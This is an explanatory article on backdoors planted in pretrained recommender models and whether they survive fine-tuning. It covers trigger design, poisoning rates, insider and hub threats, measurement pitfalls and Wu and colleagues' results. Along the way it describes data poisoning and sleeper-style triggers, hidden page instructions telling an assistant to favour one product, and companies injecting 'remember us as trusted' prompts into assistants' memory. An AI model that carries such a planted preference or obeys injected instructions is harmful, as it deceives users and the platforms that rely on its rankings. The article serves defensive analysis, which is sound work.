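# Backdoors in pretrained models that manipulate recommendations, and whether they survive fine-tuning

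## Pretrained recommenders, backdoors and how both are measured

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular user sees from a large catalogue, such as products in a shop, songs, news stories or search results. Many companies no longer train such a system from scratch. Instead, they take a model that another party (the provider) has pretrained on a large general dataset and adapt it to their own users. The platform is the company that adapts the model and serves the recommendations. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. In a recommender, an obvious choice is to plant a preference for certain products, which a platform may inherit when it adopts the model.

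### From a shopping history to a ranked list

In next-item prediction, a recommender guesses a shopper's next purchase from the ordered list of earlier ones, such as a tent, a sleeping bag, a camping stove, a water filter and a head torch. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a model for this task that later work on backdoors uses as its test model.

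SASRec holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every product in the catalogue. It looks up the vectors of the five purchases, adds to each another vector that marks its place in the order, and blends them by self-attention, which is a weighted sum whose weights depend on how the purchases relate to one another. The output at the last position is a single vector, $F$, that condenses the whole history. The score of product $i$, with vector $M_i$, is then the inner product

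$$r_i = F \cdot M_i$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the camping history gives $F = (0.9, 0.2)$. A gas cartridge at $(0.8, 0.1)$ scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, hiking socks at $(0.5, 0.6)$ score 0.57, and a phone case at $(0.1, 0.9)$ scores 0.27. Sorting by score puts the cartridge first in the ranked list, followed by the socks and then the phone case.

The model learns its vectors by predicting the next item in each purchase history. A history of five purchases provides four predictions to train on: the sleeping bag from the tent, the stove from the tent and sleeping bag, and so on. After each prediction, training adjusts the vectors slightly so that the recorded next item scores higher than products the shopper didn't buy. Training doesn't check that the recorded purchase happened. If enough histories show campers going on to buy one brand of lantern, that lantern's score rises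 for campers, whether or not anybody bought it.

### What a platform adopts and which weights it changes

One kind of pretrained model is the sequence model just described, already trained on somebody else's click data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement in *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation*. In their setup, the model's provider and the platform that uses it have the same items but different users, and neither can see the other's behaviour data. The main difficulty is that the platform cannot inspect the model's training data.

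A platform can also adopt a large language model and give it the user's history as text. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025), the prompt lists the titles a user clicked and a pool of candidate titles, and the model replies with the next title. A text encoder instead converts a product description or a search query into a vector, and a separate ranking model, or a simple comparison of vectors, chooses what to recommend. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also distinguishes language models that produce the recommendation from those that supply features to a conventional recommender. Both text-based designs take in whatever a seller writes on a product page, which matters to a defender because that text can't reach SASRec, which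 works only on item numbers.

Having chosen a model, the platform can put it into service unaltered. Wu and colleagues call this direct use, and no weight changes.

Fine-tuning continues training the model on the platform's own data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If $W_0$ is one of the provider's weight matrices, the platform ends up with $W_0 + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ has the same dimensions as $W_0$. A variant that uses less compute updates some layers and freezes the others, which keep the provider's exact weights.

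Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to shrink $\Delta W$. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes $W_0$ and builds the change out of two thin matrices, the only parts that the platform trains:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A square matrix 12,288 wide, the size Hu and colleagues mention for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, but LoRA at rank two trains only the 49,152 in $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the provider's, including its backdoor. After training, the platform can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and deploy the merged matrix. Every entry may then differ from the provider's, but $W_0$ remains a term in the sum. *BaLoRA* (2026) follows common usage in describing LoRA as a fine-tuning strategy. Under that usage, a supplier can say "we fine-tuned the model" whether or not the original weights changed.

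Prompt-tuning changes the model least. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze a whole language model and trained only a few extra vectors placed in front of the input. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a five-token prompt had 20,480 trainable parameters. In Wu and colleagues' recommender, the extra vectors depend on the user's profile, such as age and gender, and come before the click history. Because the weights stay frozen, anything the provider planted in them remains after prompt-tuning, and the added vectors can at most keep it from affecting the output.

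### Backdoors and triggers

The modern study of backdoors largely goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with embedding a hidden Trojan in a neural network's weights in 2013. *BadNets* described a situation that adopters still face. A customer obtains a trained network from someone else, tests its accuracy on held-out examples and accepts it if the score is good enough. A malicious network passes this test because it misbehaves only on inputs with a secret property that the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues named this property the backdoor trigger.

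Their best-known demonstration was a detector for US traffic signs. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. On unmarked signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, a gap too small for an acceptance test to catch. The researchers then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

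They planted the behaviour with poisoned data, meaning training examples that an attacker has altered or added. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker usually takes a fraction of the training set (the poisoning rate), inserts the trigger into each of those examples and changes the correct answer to the one the attacker wants. The model learns to give that answer when the trigger appears, because the trigger predicts it very well.

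*BadNets* also contains an early test of persistence, the survival of a backdoor through later training on data without poison. Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. It then classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. In a network retrained from a clean US network, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. The 25% drop reported in the abstract comes from a version in which the researchers deliberately amplified the network's response to the trigger. Two details limit what these results imply for recommender platforms. First, the retraining replaced only the last three layers and kept the convolutional layers, which contained the trigger detector. Second, the backdoor survived as a tendency to misclassify signs, whereas an attacker promoting a product needs the model to keep giving one particular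 answer.

A backdoor in a recommender promotes a target item, the product or document that the attacker wants ranked higher. The trigger can be a string in a product's title, a word in a search query or a property of the user. Wu and colleagues aimed their attack on sequence models at men in one dataset and at people in their twenties in another. When they aimed it at all users, the attack no longer depended on a trigger, so it is better described as a planted bias than a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* cites a backdoor that fine-tuning itself activates, so a test of the model as delivered would not find it.

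Searching for a backdoor's trigger can be hard, even in a simple model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a toy example. A small language model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but it agrees with the user if the question begins with an arbitrary two-word phrase. Someone testing the model by question and answer would have to guess that phrase from a very large number of possibilities.

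There is less evidence on recommenders than this literature might suggest, because a study can only tell adopters whether a backdoor survives if it fine-tunes a pretrained recommender that contains one. *BadNets* tested whether a backdoor survives retraining, but in image classifiers. Ning and colleagues put a backdoor in a recommender but measured it straight after training on the poisoned data, with no later fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues studied a backdoor in a pretrained recommender that was then fine-tuned.

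### The measures, on ten users

The table gives invented figures for a shop that has 50 products and shows each user a list of three. The shop's model contains a backdoor whose target item is a lantern and whose trigger is a string in the lantern's title. For each of ten users, the table gives the rank of the product the user bought next and the lantern's rank under three versions of its title: the plain title, the title with a near miss (a string that resembles the trigger), and the title with the trigger.

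| User | True next item, plain title | Lantern, plain title | Lantern, near miss | Lantern, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 40 | 38 | 1 |
| G | 12 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 27 | 25 | 3 |
| I | 7 | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| J | 15 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

HIT@K is the share of users whose true next item is among the top K. At K = 3, this is true for users A, C, E, F and H, so HIT@3 is 0.5.

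NDCG@K (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also gives more credit for higher positions. With one correct item per user, a user scores $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ if the item is in the top K and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. The ten users' scores add up to 3.76, so NDCG@3, their average, is 0.38. Most of this literature reports clean performance, meaning how well the model does its normal job, using HIT and NDCG on inputs without the trigger.

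The exposure rate is the share of users who have a given item in their top K. With the plain title, the lantern is in only D's top K, so its exposure rate is 0.1. With the trigger, it is in the top K of everyone except I, and the rate rises to 0.9.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it depends on what counts as success. If the attacker wants first place, seven users qualify and the ASR is 0.7. If a place in the top three is enough, the ASR equals the exposure rate, 0.9. Published definitions differ in the same way. Ning and colleagues count a success when their language model, which names a single product, names the one with the trigger, while Wu and colleagues use the HIT@N of the target items as their success rate. Attacks should therefore not be ranked by comparing one kind of percentage with the other.

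The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the true trigger on which the attacker's result still appears. If only first place counts, the near-miss title produces that result for user B alone, a rate of 0.1, and the plain title produces it for no one. If any place in the top three counts, the near-miss rate rises to 0.2 because user D is included. But D also gets the lantern with the plain title, so D may simply like lanterns. Because a recommender's target item has some legitimate buyers, the false trigger rate means little unless it is compared with the results for the plain title.

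Papers report how often a backdoor activates without its full trigger, but they test this in two different ways. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) measures how often half of a two-part trigger activates the backdoor, and reports a rate below 10% for one of its models. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) ran 5,000 ordinary queries that contained no trigger, and backdoors with triggers of two or three words activated on at most 0.3% of them, or about 15 queries. A low rate helps the attacker because a platform is then unlikely to find the backdoor by chance during normal testing.

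Accuracy is also a poor way to detect a backdoor. If the trigger is activated in the invented shop and the other products keep their order, the lantern pushes E's true next item from third place to fourth, and no one else loses a hit. HIT@3 falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, while the lantern's exposure increases ninefold.

The names of these measures can mislead. *RaSeRec* (2024), an ordinary paper on recommendation, uses "target item" for the user's true next item, so a high hit rate means the recommender is accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), the hit ratio is the exposure rate of the attacker's items, so a high value means the attack is working. NDCG can also measure either accuracy or attack success. For the lantern, it measures attack success and rises from 0.05 with the plain title to 0.81 with the trigger.

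The denominator also varies between papers. *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (2022) excludes users who have already interacted with the item, so if I had already bought the lantern, the triggered exposure rate would be nine out of nine. *PACT* (2026) reports the mean number of target articles in a user's top K, which can exceed one when there are several targets.

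The size of the catalogue matters more than any of this. Kang and McAuley ranked the true item against 100 sampled alternatives. *RaSeRec* ranked it against every product, and on a dataset of beauty products SASRec put the right one in the top ten for only about 6% of users. Exposure also depends on catalogue size. In a catalogue of 130,000 items, an average product appears in the top ten of fewer than one user in 10,000, so an attack can multiply its exposure a hundredfold and still not reach more than 99% of users. A reported multiple is therefore hard to interpret without the exposure rates before and after the attack.

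### Other ways to push a product

An item that suddenly appears in everyone's recommendations may have been promoted by fake accounts, the oldest method, rather than by a backdoor. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), the attacker registers fake users who rate the target item highly, along with a limited number of other items chosen to promote the target as much as possible. The platform trains on its own log, including the fake ratings, and the item rises in its recommendations. But because the platform owns the log, it can look for the fake accounts, delete them and retrain.

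The boundary is not sharp, because fake accounts are a way of delivering poison and can produce either a simple boost in popularity or a true backdoor. Ning and colleagues use fake users to plant their backdoor. Wu and colleagues point out that fake users can also poison the provider's log, in which case the damage arrives inside the pretrained model. The platform cannot clean up that log, because it controls only its own.

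An attacker can use persuasive page text without any access to training. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" into product descriptions to change how often a language model recommended the products. *PACT* deals with the same problem in news, where someone rewrites an article to make it more promotional. Even a model trained without tampering is vulnerable, because the platform wants it to respond to the wording of descriptions.

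A page can also contain instructions telling an AI assistant to recommend one product and ignore the others. These instructions may be invisible to human visitors. In this attack, called prompt injection, the assistant reads the page and treats the text as a command. Slides by Vassilev for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology classify prompt injection as an attack at inference time, when the model is in use. They treat attacks at training time separately, and note there that open models make backdoor poisoning possible.

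In principle, showing the same page to a similar model trained without the backdoor can distinguish a trigger from flattering text or planted commands. The text and commands will probably still have some effect because they work through their meaning, while a trigger, which need not mean anything, should have none. However, platforms rarely have such a model to compare with the one they downloaded.

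The remedies differ too. Deleting a hidden command or a boastful sentence fixes the problem for that page. Deleting a trigger from a title also stops the effect for that product, but the rule remains in the model's weights. The next title with the same string will activate it, on this platform and possibly on every other one that adopted the same model.

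## Working out who could plant a trigger and who would profit

Before testing a pretrained model, a platform should work out who could have planted a backdoor in it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach: the training data, the weights, an adapter that other people will download, or the upload page of a service that fine-tunes models for customers. A platform can do the same for its own model by identifying who had access at each stage, from first training to deployment.

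### Four ways in

The provider is in the strongest position because it chooses the data and the training method, and can test a backdoor as often as it likes before release. An employee who can alter the training run has almost the same power. Neither needs to know which platforms will adopt the model or what data those platforms will fine-tune it on, although without that knowledge they can only guess whether the backdoor will survive. The attacker may need to know the catalogue, however, because a model that works on item numbers can't promote a product it has no number for. A text-based model is less restricted, since a brand name is the same text in every shop.

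Outsiders can inspect the weights a provider releases, but not the training that produced them. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the software security company Semgrep, argues that outsiders can barely predict what a model will do even when its weights are public, and that independent auditors should examine the data and the training. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real issue is integrity, which requires attested lineage, reproducible training and a way to tell whether the file has been tampered with.

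These measures guard against different attackers. A signature on the file reveals whether someone altered the model after release, but a dishonest provider can sign a backdoored model. An auditor could catch that provider by repeating the training, if the provider published its data and the auditor could afford the run. But if the original data contained the poison, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor.

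That can happen without the provider's knowledge, because a company with no connection to the provider can still influence a language model by publishing text. As Anthropic notes, pretraining data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone may write something that a model later learns from. The attacker controls only those pages and doesn't need to know the model's size or who is building it. According to Anthropic, making sure a provider collects the pages is harder than writing enough of them.

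An attacker has better odds with some sources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. The provider can filter the text it collects, but the platform normally never sees that text. Poisoned text doesn't reach a model trained only on clicks, where the nearest equivalent is fake accounts whose clicks enter the provider's log.

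Fake users, sellers who write product text and anyone who supplies labelled examples could poison the platform's own fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues mention that companies often buy such examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied. The attacker needs to get examples into the data but doesn't need to see any weights. The platform can check the data, because it holds all of it and can trace who supplied each part. If it outsources the whole training job, as Ning and colleagues say many smaller companies do to save on computing, the contractor gains most of a provider's power. Poisoning at this stage also helps the attacker because no clean training follows until the platform next updates the model.

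To distribute a backdoored model, an attacker needs only an account on a hub, a website where people share models. They can take a clean model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result under a plausible name. They can also share just an adapter, such as a pair of small LoRA matrices, for others to add to a model they already trust. They don't need access to the platform's training or to know who will download the file, but somebody has to choose their version over the original. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone uploaded a model that looked just like the real one but inserted false information. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) discusses poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and poisoned datasets as ways to attack coding agents.

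The platform can check more in this case, because it may be able to get the original for comparison. If the uploader claims that the file is an exact copy, a checksum will show whether it is. If they claim to have improved the model, the weights will differ anyway, so a difference alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor. With an adapter, the platform can run the same product titles through the base model with and without it, and if the model favours a product only when the adapter is on, the adapter must be the cause. This comparison only exposes a backdoor if the titles include the trigger, and it's no longer possible once someone has merged the adapter and discarded the original weights.

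Access doesn't guarantee that an attack will work. When Li and colleagues ran published attacks under uniform conditions, the results depended heavily on the model. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on modern open ones. A method for planting a backdoor in one language and activating it in another had reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger models, but it failed entirely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had one to four billion parameters. A platform therefore can't infer its own risk from an attack on a different model.

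### Who sets the trigger off, and what that is worth

The most marketable trigger is a string that a seller can add to a product title. Ning and colleagues describe how an engineer or data scientist inside the company might plant a backdoor that responds to a short string, then sell the string to retailers, who would add it to the titles of products they want to promote. The insider doesn't have to know in advance which products those will be, and a retailer can test the string without understanding the model, by adding it to a title and checking whether views go up.

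In the invented shop, the trigger raised the lantern's exposure rate from 0.1 to 0.9. With 100,000 shoppers a month, another 80,000 people would see the lantern. If one in 200 of them bought it and the seller made $10 on each, the string would be worth $4,000 a month to that seller. The insider could sell the string to other sellers too, but a list of three has room for only three triggered products. Each additional seller would make the string less valuable to the others, and an odd string is easier to notice when it appears in many titles. Ning and colleagues did not test such competition, since they put the trigger into only one candidate item in each test.

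A shopper can also set off a backdoor without knowing it, by typing a word such as "waterproof" into the search box. The seller gets the benefit of a search advertisement without paying per click. Nobody has to edit a listing, so there is no suspicious title to find. However, the attacker must choose the beneficiary when planting the backdoor and can't easily resell it to someone else later. A common trigger word brings more traffic, but it will also come up in the platform's ordinary tests, where somebody may notice that the same brand of jacket always ranks first.

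If the trigger is membership of a user group, neither seller nor shopper has to do anything to activate it. The model only needs to receive the user's age or gender, or to infer the group from past behaviour. The commercial equivalent is targeted advertising. Such a backdoor can be hard to see in overall figures. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and a backdoor raises a product's exposure within it from 1% to 50%. Exposure across all users rises only to 5.9%, which a platform might mistake for a successful product launch. To see what happened, the platform would have to break its exposure figures down by the right groups.

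The beneficiary may also want to hurt a rival. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If a recommender relied on such a model to read product reviews, a competitor's brand name could be the trigger. The competitor would then set off the trigger every time it listed a product, unless it changed its name.

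Some providers have a motive to manipulate recommendations themselves, because they sell goods or have partners who do. Semgrep notes that providers already shape their models' behaviour deliberately, for example by training them to refuse certain requests, and that one user may see as poisoning what another sees as alignment. A provider that favoured its own products could call this a business decision. A platform can more usefully ask whether the provider disclosed the preference, since the effect on the ranking is the same either way.

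### How little poison is enough

Earlier research on pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. That would make large models safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more text. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per parameter. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's data to teach it to produce gibberish after a particular trigger.

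They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The attack didn't work reliably at any size with only 100 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few novels. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. One likely reason the attack still worked on the largest model is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

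Making a model quietly prefer one brand of lantern is very different from making it produce gibberish. A second experiment came a little closer, because its backdoor shifted the output in a chosen direction. The researchers took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The uncertainty about larger models matters less for recommendations than it might elsewhere, since a platform that ranks products for every visitor may well prefer a small model.

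The second experiment also tested whether training on clean data removes the backdoor. Once nearly every triggered input produced German, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a short test could have ranked the two wrongly. Because they compared only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues decline to draw a general rule. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the instruction and safety training that normally follows pretraining, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

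Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. This suggests that a large click log may not protect a platform from a few hostile examples. However, the experiment mixed the poisoned and clean data together, so the result may not apply to a platform that fine-tunes on clean data after the poisoning.

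A much smaller demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, got more press. Digital Trends described it in July 2026, relying on a report in The Register. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then gave it ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The job took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise.

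Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes Paxton-Fear as saying "I did a proper backdoor". Neither article identifies a trigger or gives a success rate, so it's hard to tell whether the model wrote bad code only under a condition she chose or whenever it wrote code. The test is good evidence that tampering with a downloaded model takes few resources, but it doesn't show that ten web pages could do the same to a model during pretraining, because she controlled the fine-tuning.

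| Test | Poison that was enough | Recommender? | Clean training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 documents in pretraining | No | None |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | Varied with the mixture | No | More pretraining, which slowly weakened the backdoor |
| Ning and colleagues, title trigger | 1% of training examples | Yes | None |
| Paxton-Fear, vulnerable code | Ten examples in fine-tuning | No | None reported |

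These figures show how cheaply someone can put a backdoor into a model, but not how much of the backdoor would survive fine-tuning in a shop's recommender.

### Whether anyone has done it

None of the work cited so far documents a commercial backdoor in a deployed recommender. Wu, Ning and their colleagues ran their attacks in laboratories. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. That admission carries some weight coming from a security company, but it is only weak reassurance. Semgrep also says that no reliable way to detect such backdoors exists, and a platform that found one might keep quiet about it.

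Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the hub Hugging Face. That figure doesn't measure how many models have planted preferences. Malicious code threatens the computer that runs it, and a file scanner can look for it. A planted preference consists of ordinary numbers among the model's other weights, so a model can pass the scan and still promote a particular seller's products.

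There is much better evidence that companies want to influence AI recommendations and will use underhand methods to do it. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons or similar links. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. It asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add, and its promoters advertised it as a growth hack.

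Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. Unlike a backdoor, which is in the model's weights, the instruction sits in one person's saved memories, where that person can find and delete it. A defender therefore couldn't remove it by retraining or replacing the model.

The Microsoft cases could suggest that respectable companies would buy a trigger string if somebody offered it, since adding a few characters to a title takes no more effort than adding a button. They could also suggest that these companies have little need for one, because buttons, advertisements and fake reviews are already available and don't require a corrupt engineer. The second guess seems more plausible for a typical small seller. It is less convincing for a large one, because each button reaches only the people who click it, while a backdoor in a popular model could reach every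 customer of every shop that uses it.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or "pre-trained components used in training". The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The Act calls this company the provider, but it will often be the platform rather than the company that pretrained the model.

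Most recommenders fall outside the rule. A system counts as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. Annex III does not cover recommending goods, songs or news articles, but it does cover recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, so a job site's recommender may well qualify.

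The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that amendments effective July 27 had moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Even after those dates, Article 15 will not require an ordinary online shop to check a model it downloads for a backdoor. A supplier's statement that a recommender complies with the AI Act is not evidence that anyone has checked it for one.

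## What a planted preference does in a model of user behaviour

In 2023, Wu and colleagues planted a preference for certain products in a pretrained recommender, gave the model to a simulated platform and fine-tuned it on that platform's clicks. More than three years later, this appears to be the only published experiment that combines a pretrained recommender, a planted preference and fine-tuning. Anyone making decisions about a pretrained recommender will therefore rely on it heavily, but it is a five-page conference paper with two datasets and one small model, and its main figures need some interpretation.

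### How the preference gets in

The model is SASRec, and the simpler of the two attacks falsifies the next item it learns to predict. Wu and colleagues took a real user's history and, with a probability of one half, replaced the recorded next item with a target item from the same category. For example, a camper who bought one brand of gas cartridge would then appear to have bought the attacker's brand. The rest of the history is genuine, so it still looks like a real shopper's, and the model still learns that campers buy gas cartridges. To target a group, the provider swaps items only in that group's histories.

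One half is a very high poisoning rate. Ning and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training examples for their language-model recommender. Only someone who controls the training data could rewrite as much of it as Wu and colleagues did, so their results show what a dishonest provider can achieve but are weak evidence of what a seller with a few fake accounts could do.

The other attack is designed for platforms that will prompt-tune the model. The provider can't know which profile-based vectors the platform will end up with, but it can make a good guess by prompt-tuning a clean model on its own users. It then plants the preference so that the model responds to these stand-in vectors. The attack works if the platform's vectors, such as those for a young man, are similar enough to the provider's. Wu and colleagues report that the simpler method of training the vectors and the model together was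 ineffective when the platform later trained its own vectors, but they give no figures for this.

The experiments split each of two public shopping datasets by user activity. The provider received the data from users with at least ten clicks, and the platform received the rest.

| | CIKM | AliEC |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the shared catalogue | 130,000 | 109,000 |
| Provider's users | 60,000 | 98,000 |
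| Provider's clicks | 2 million | 8.9 million |
| Platform's users | 31,000 | just over 6,000 |
| Platform's clicks | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Target group | Men | People aged 20 to 30 |

The target items were 300 products picked at random. The split of users between provider and platform is partly realistic, because a platform with little data has the most to gain from someone else's model. But both sets of users come from the same dataset, so the platform's customers probably resemble the provider's more closely than they would in practice.

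### Exposure before and after fine-tuning

The table shows the HIT@5 that Wu and colleagues reported for the target items under the simpler attack. The last two columns convert it into the average number of target items in a user's top five.

| Users attacked | Clean model | Attacked model, unaltered | Attacked model, fine-tuned | Target items in top five, unaltered | Target items in top five, fine-tuned |
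|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, CIKM | 0.002 | 0.649 | 0.456 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All, AliEC | 0.010 | 0.789 | 0.639 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Men, CIKM | 0.002 | 0.755 | 0.033 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Aged 20 to 30, AliEC | 0.009 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The conversion depends on an inference, because the paper doesn't state the unit. The figures can't be fractions of users, since some of them exceed 1. The most plausible reading is that they are percentages: for each target item, the percentage of users who have it in their top five, averaged over the 300 items. If so, multiplying by 300 gives the number of target items in an average list. For the attack on all CIKM users, that is

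$$300 \times 0.649\% = 1.947$$

or about 1.9 of the five places. The clean model gives 300 × 0.002% = 0.006, which is one target item in roughly every 170 lists. After fine-tuning the figure is still about 1.4.

Several other numbers fit this reading. A list of five can hold at most five target items, so the average over 300 items can't exceed 5/300, or 1.667%. The highest HIT@5 in the paper is 1.649, which would mean that this version of the attack fills almost every place with target items. In a completely full list, NDCG gives an average credit of 0.59 per place, which matches the ratio of NDCG@5 to HIT@5 in that version. The clean model's 0.002 is also believable as a percentage for 300 random products, since five places shared among 130,000 products give an average exposure of about 0.004%. If 0.002 were a fraction, the clean model would be showing those 300 products about 50 times as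 often as the average product.

The effect is less dramatic for a single seller. The backdoored model puts an average target item in the top five for about 200 of the CIKM platform's 31,000 users, compared with fewer than one for the clean model. After fine-tuning, the number falls to about 140. The gain is split among 300 products, and the experiment didn't test whether a provider promoting only one product could achieve a larger gain.

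Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that the attacks raise exposure "by hundreds of times" over the clean model. On CIKM, the attack on all users multiplies exposure by about 325, although the clean figure is reported to so few digits that the true multiple could be anywhere from 260 to 430. On AliEC, the same attack multiplies exposure by 79 and the group attack by 30. The attack on all AliEC users reaches the hundreds only when compared with a model trained on the platform's own data, which recommended the target items even less often than the clean pretrained model did.

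One entry in the paper must be wrong. For CIKM users outside the target group, one version of the prompt attack has a HIT@10 of 0.017 and a HIT@5 of 0.072, but HIT@10 can't be lower than HIT@5 because anything in the top five is also in the top ten. The row's summary figure for the gap between the groups, 44.6, also doesn't follow from the printed values, although the summary figures in the other rows do. This looks like a typing error, but it makes the row's figures for non-target users unusable.

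### Why fine-tuning removed one preference and spared another

Fine-tuning cut the target items' exposure among men on CIKM by 96% but didn't change it among 20-to-30-year-olds on AliEC. When the attack targeted all users, fine-tuning cut exposure by 30% on CIKM and 19% on AliEC. Wu and colleagues conclude from the all-user results that fine-tuning is a relatively good defence. That seems generous, since the target items still fill 27% of the top-five places on CIKM and 38% on AliEC. Wu and colleagues don't explain why the two group results differ, so what follows is inference.

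Fine-tuning on CIKM removed most of the preference itself. Exposure fell from 0.755 to 0.033 for men and from 0.234 to 0.016 for other users. The simpler attack gives the model only the click history to identify men, so fine-tuning could have confused it about who is a man, but then exposure should have evened out between the groups rather than fallen for both.

The amount of data explains the difference between the datasets better. The CIKM platform has about 1.5 clicks per product and the AliEC platform about 0.3. Clean training directly lowers a planted product's score only when it uses that product as an example of one a shopper didn't click. If training draws one unclicked product at random for each click, a single pass through the AliEC clicks misses about three quarters of the catalogue, compared with about a fifth on CIKM. Training may therefore never have directly lowered the scores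 of many planted products on AliEC. This could matter a great deal because the model is small and almost all its weights are product vectors, which contain about 7 million numbers on AliEC, compared with tens of thousands in the layer that combines them.

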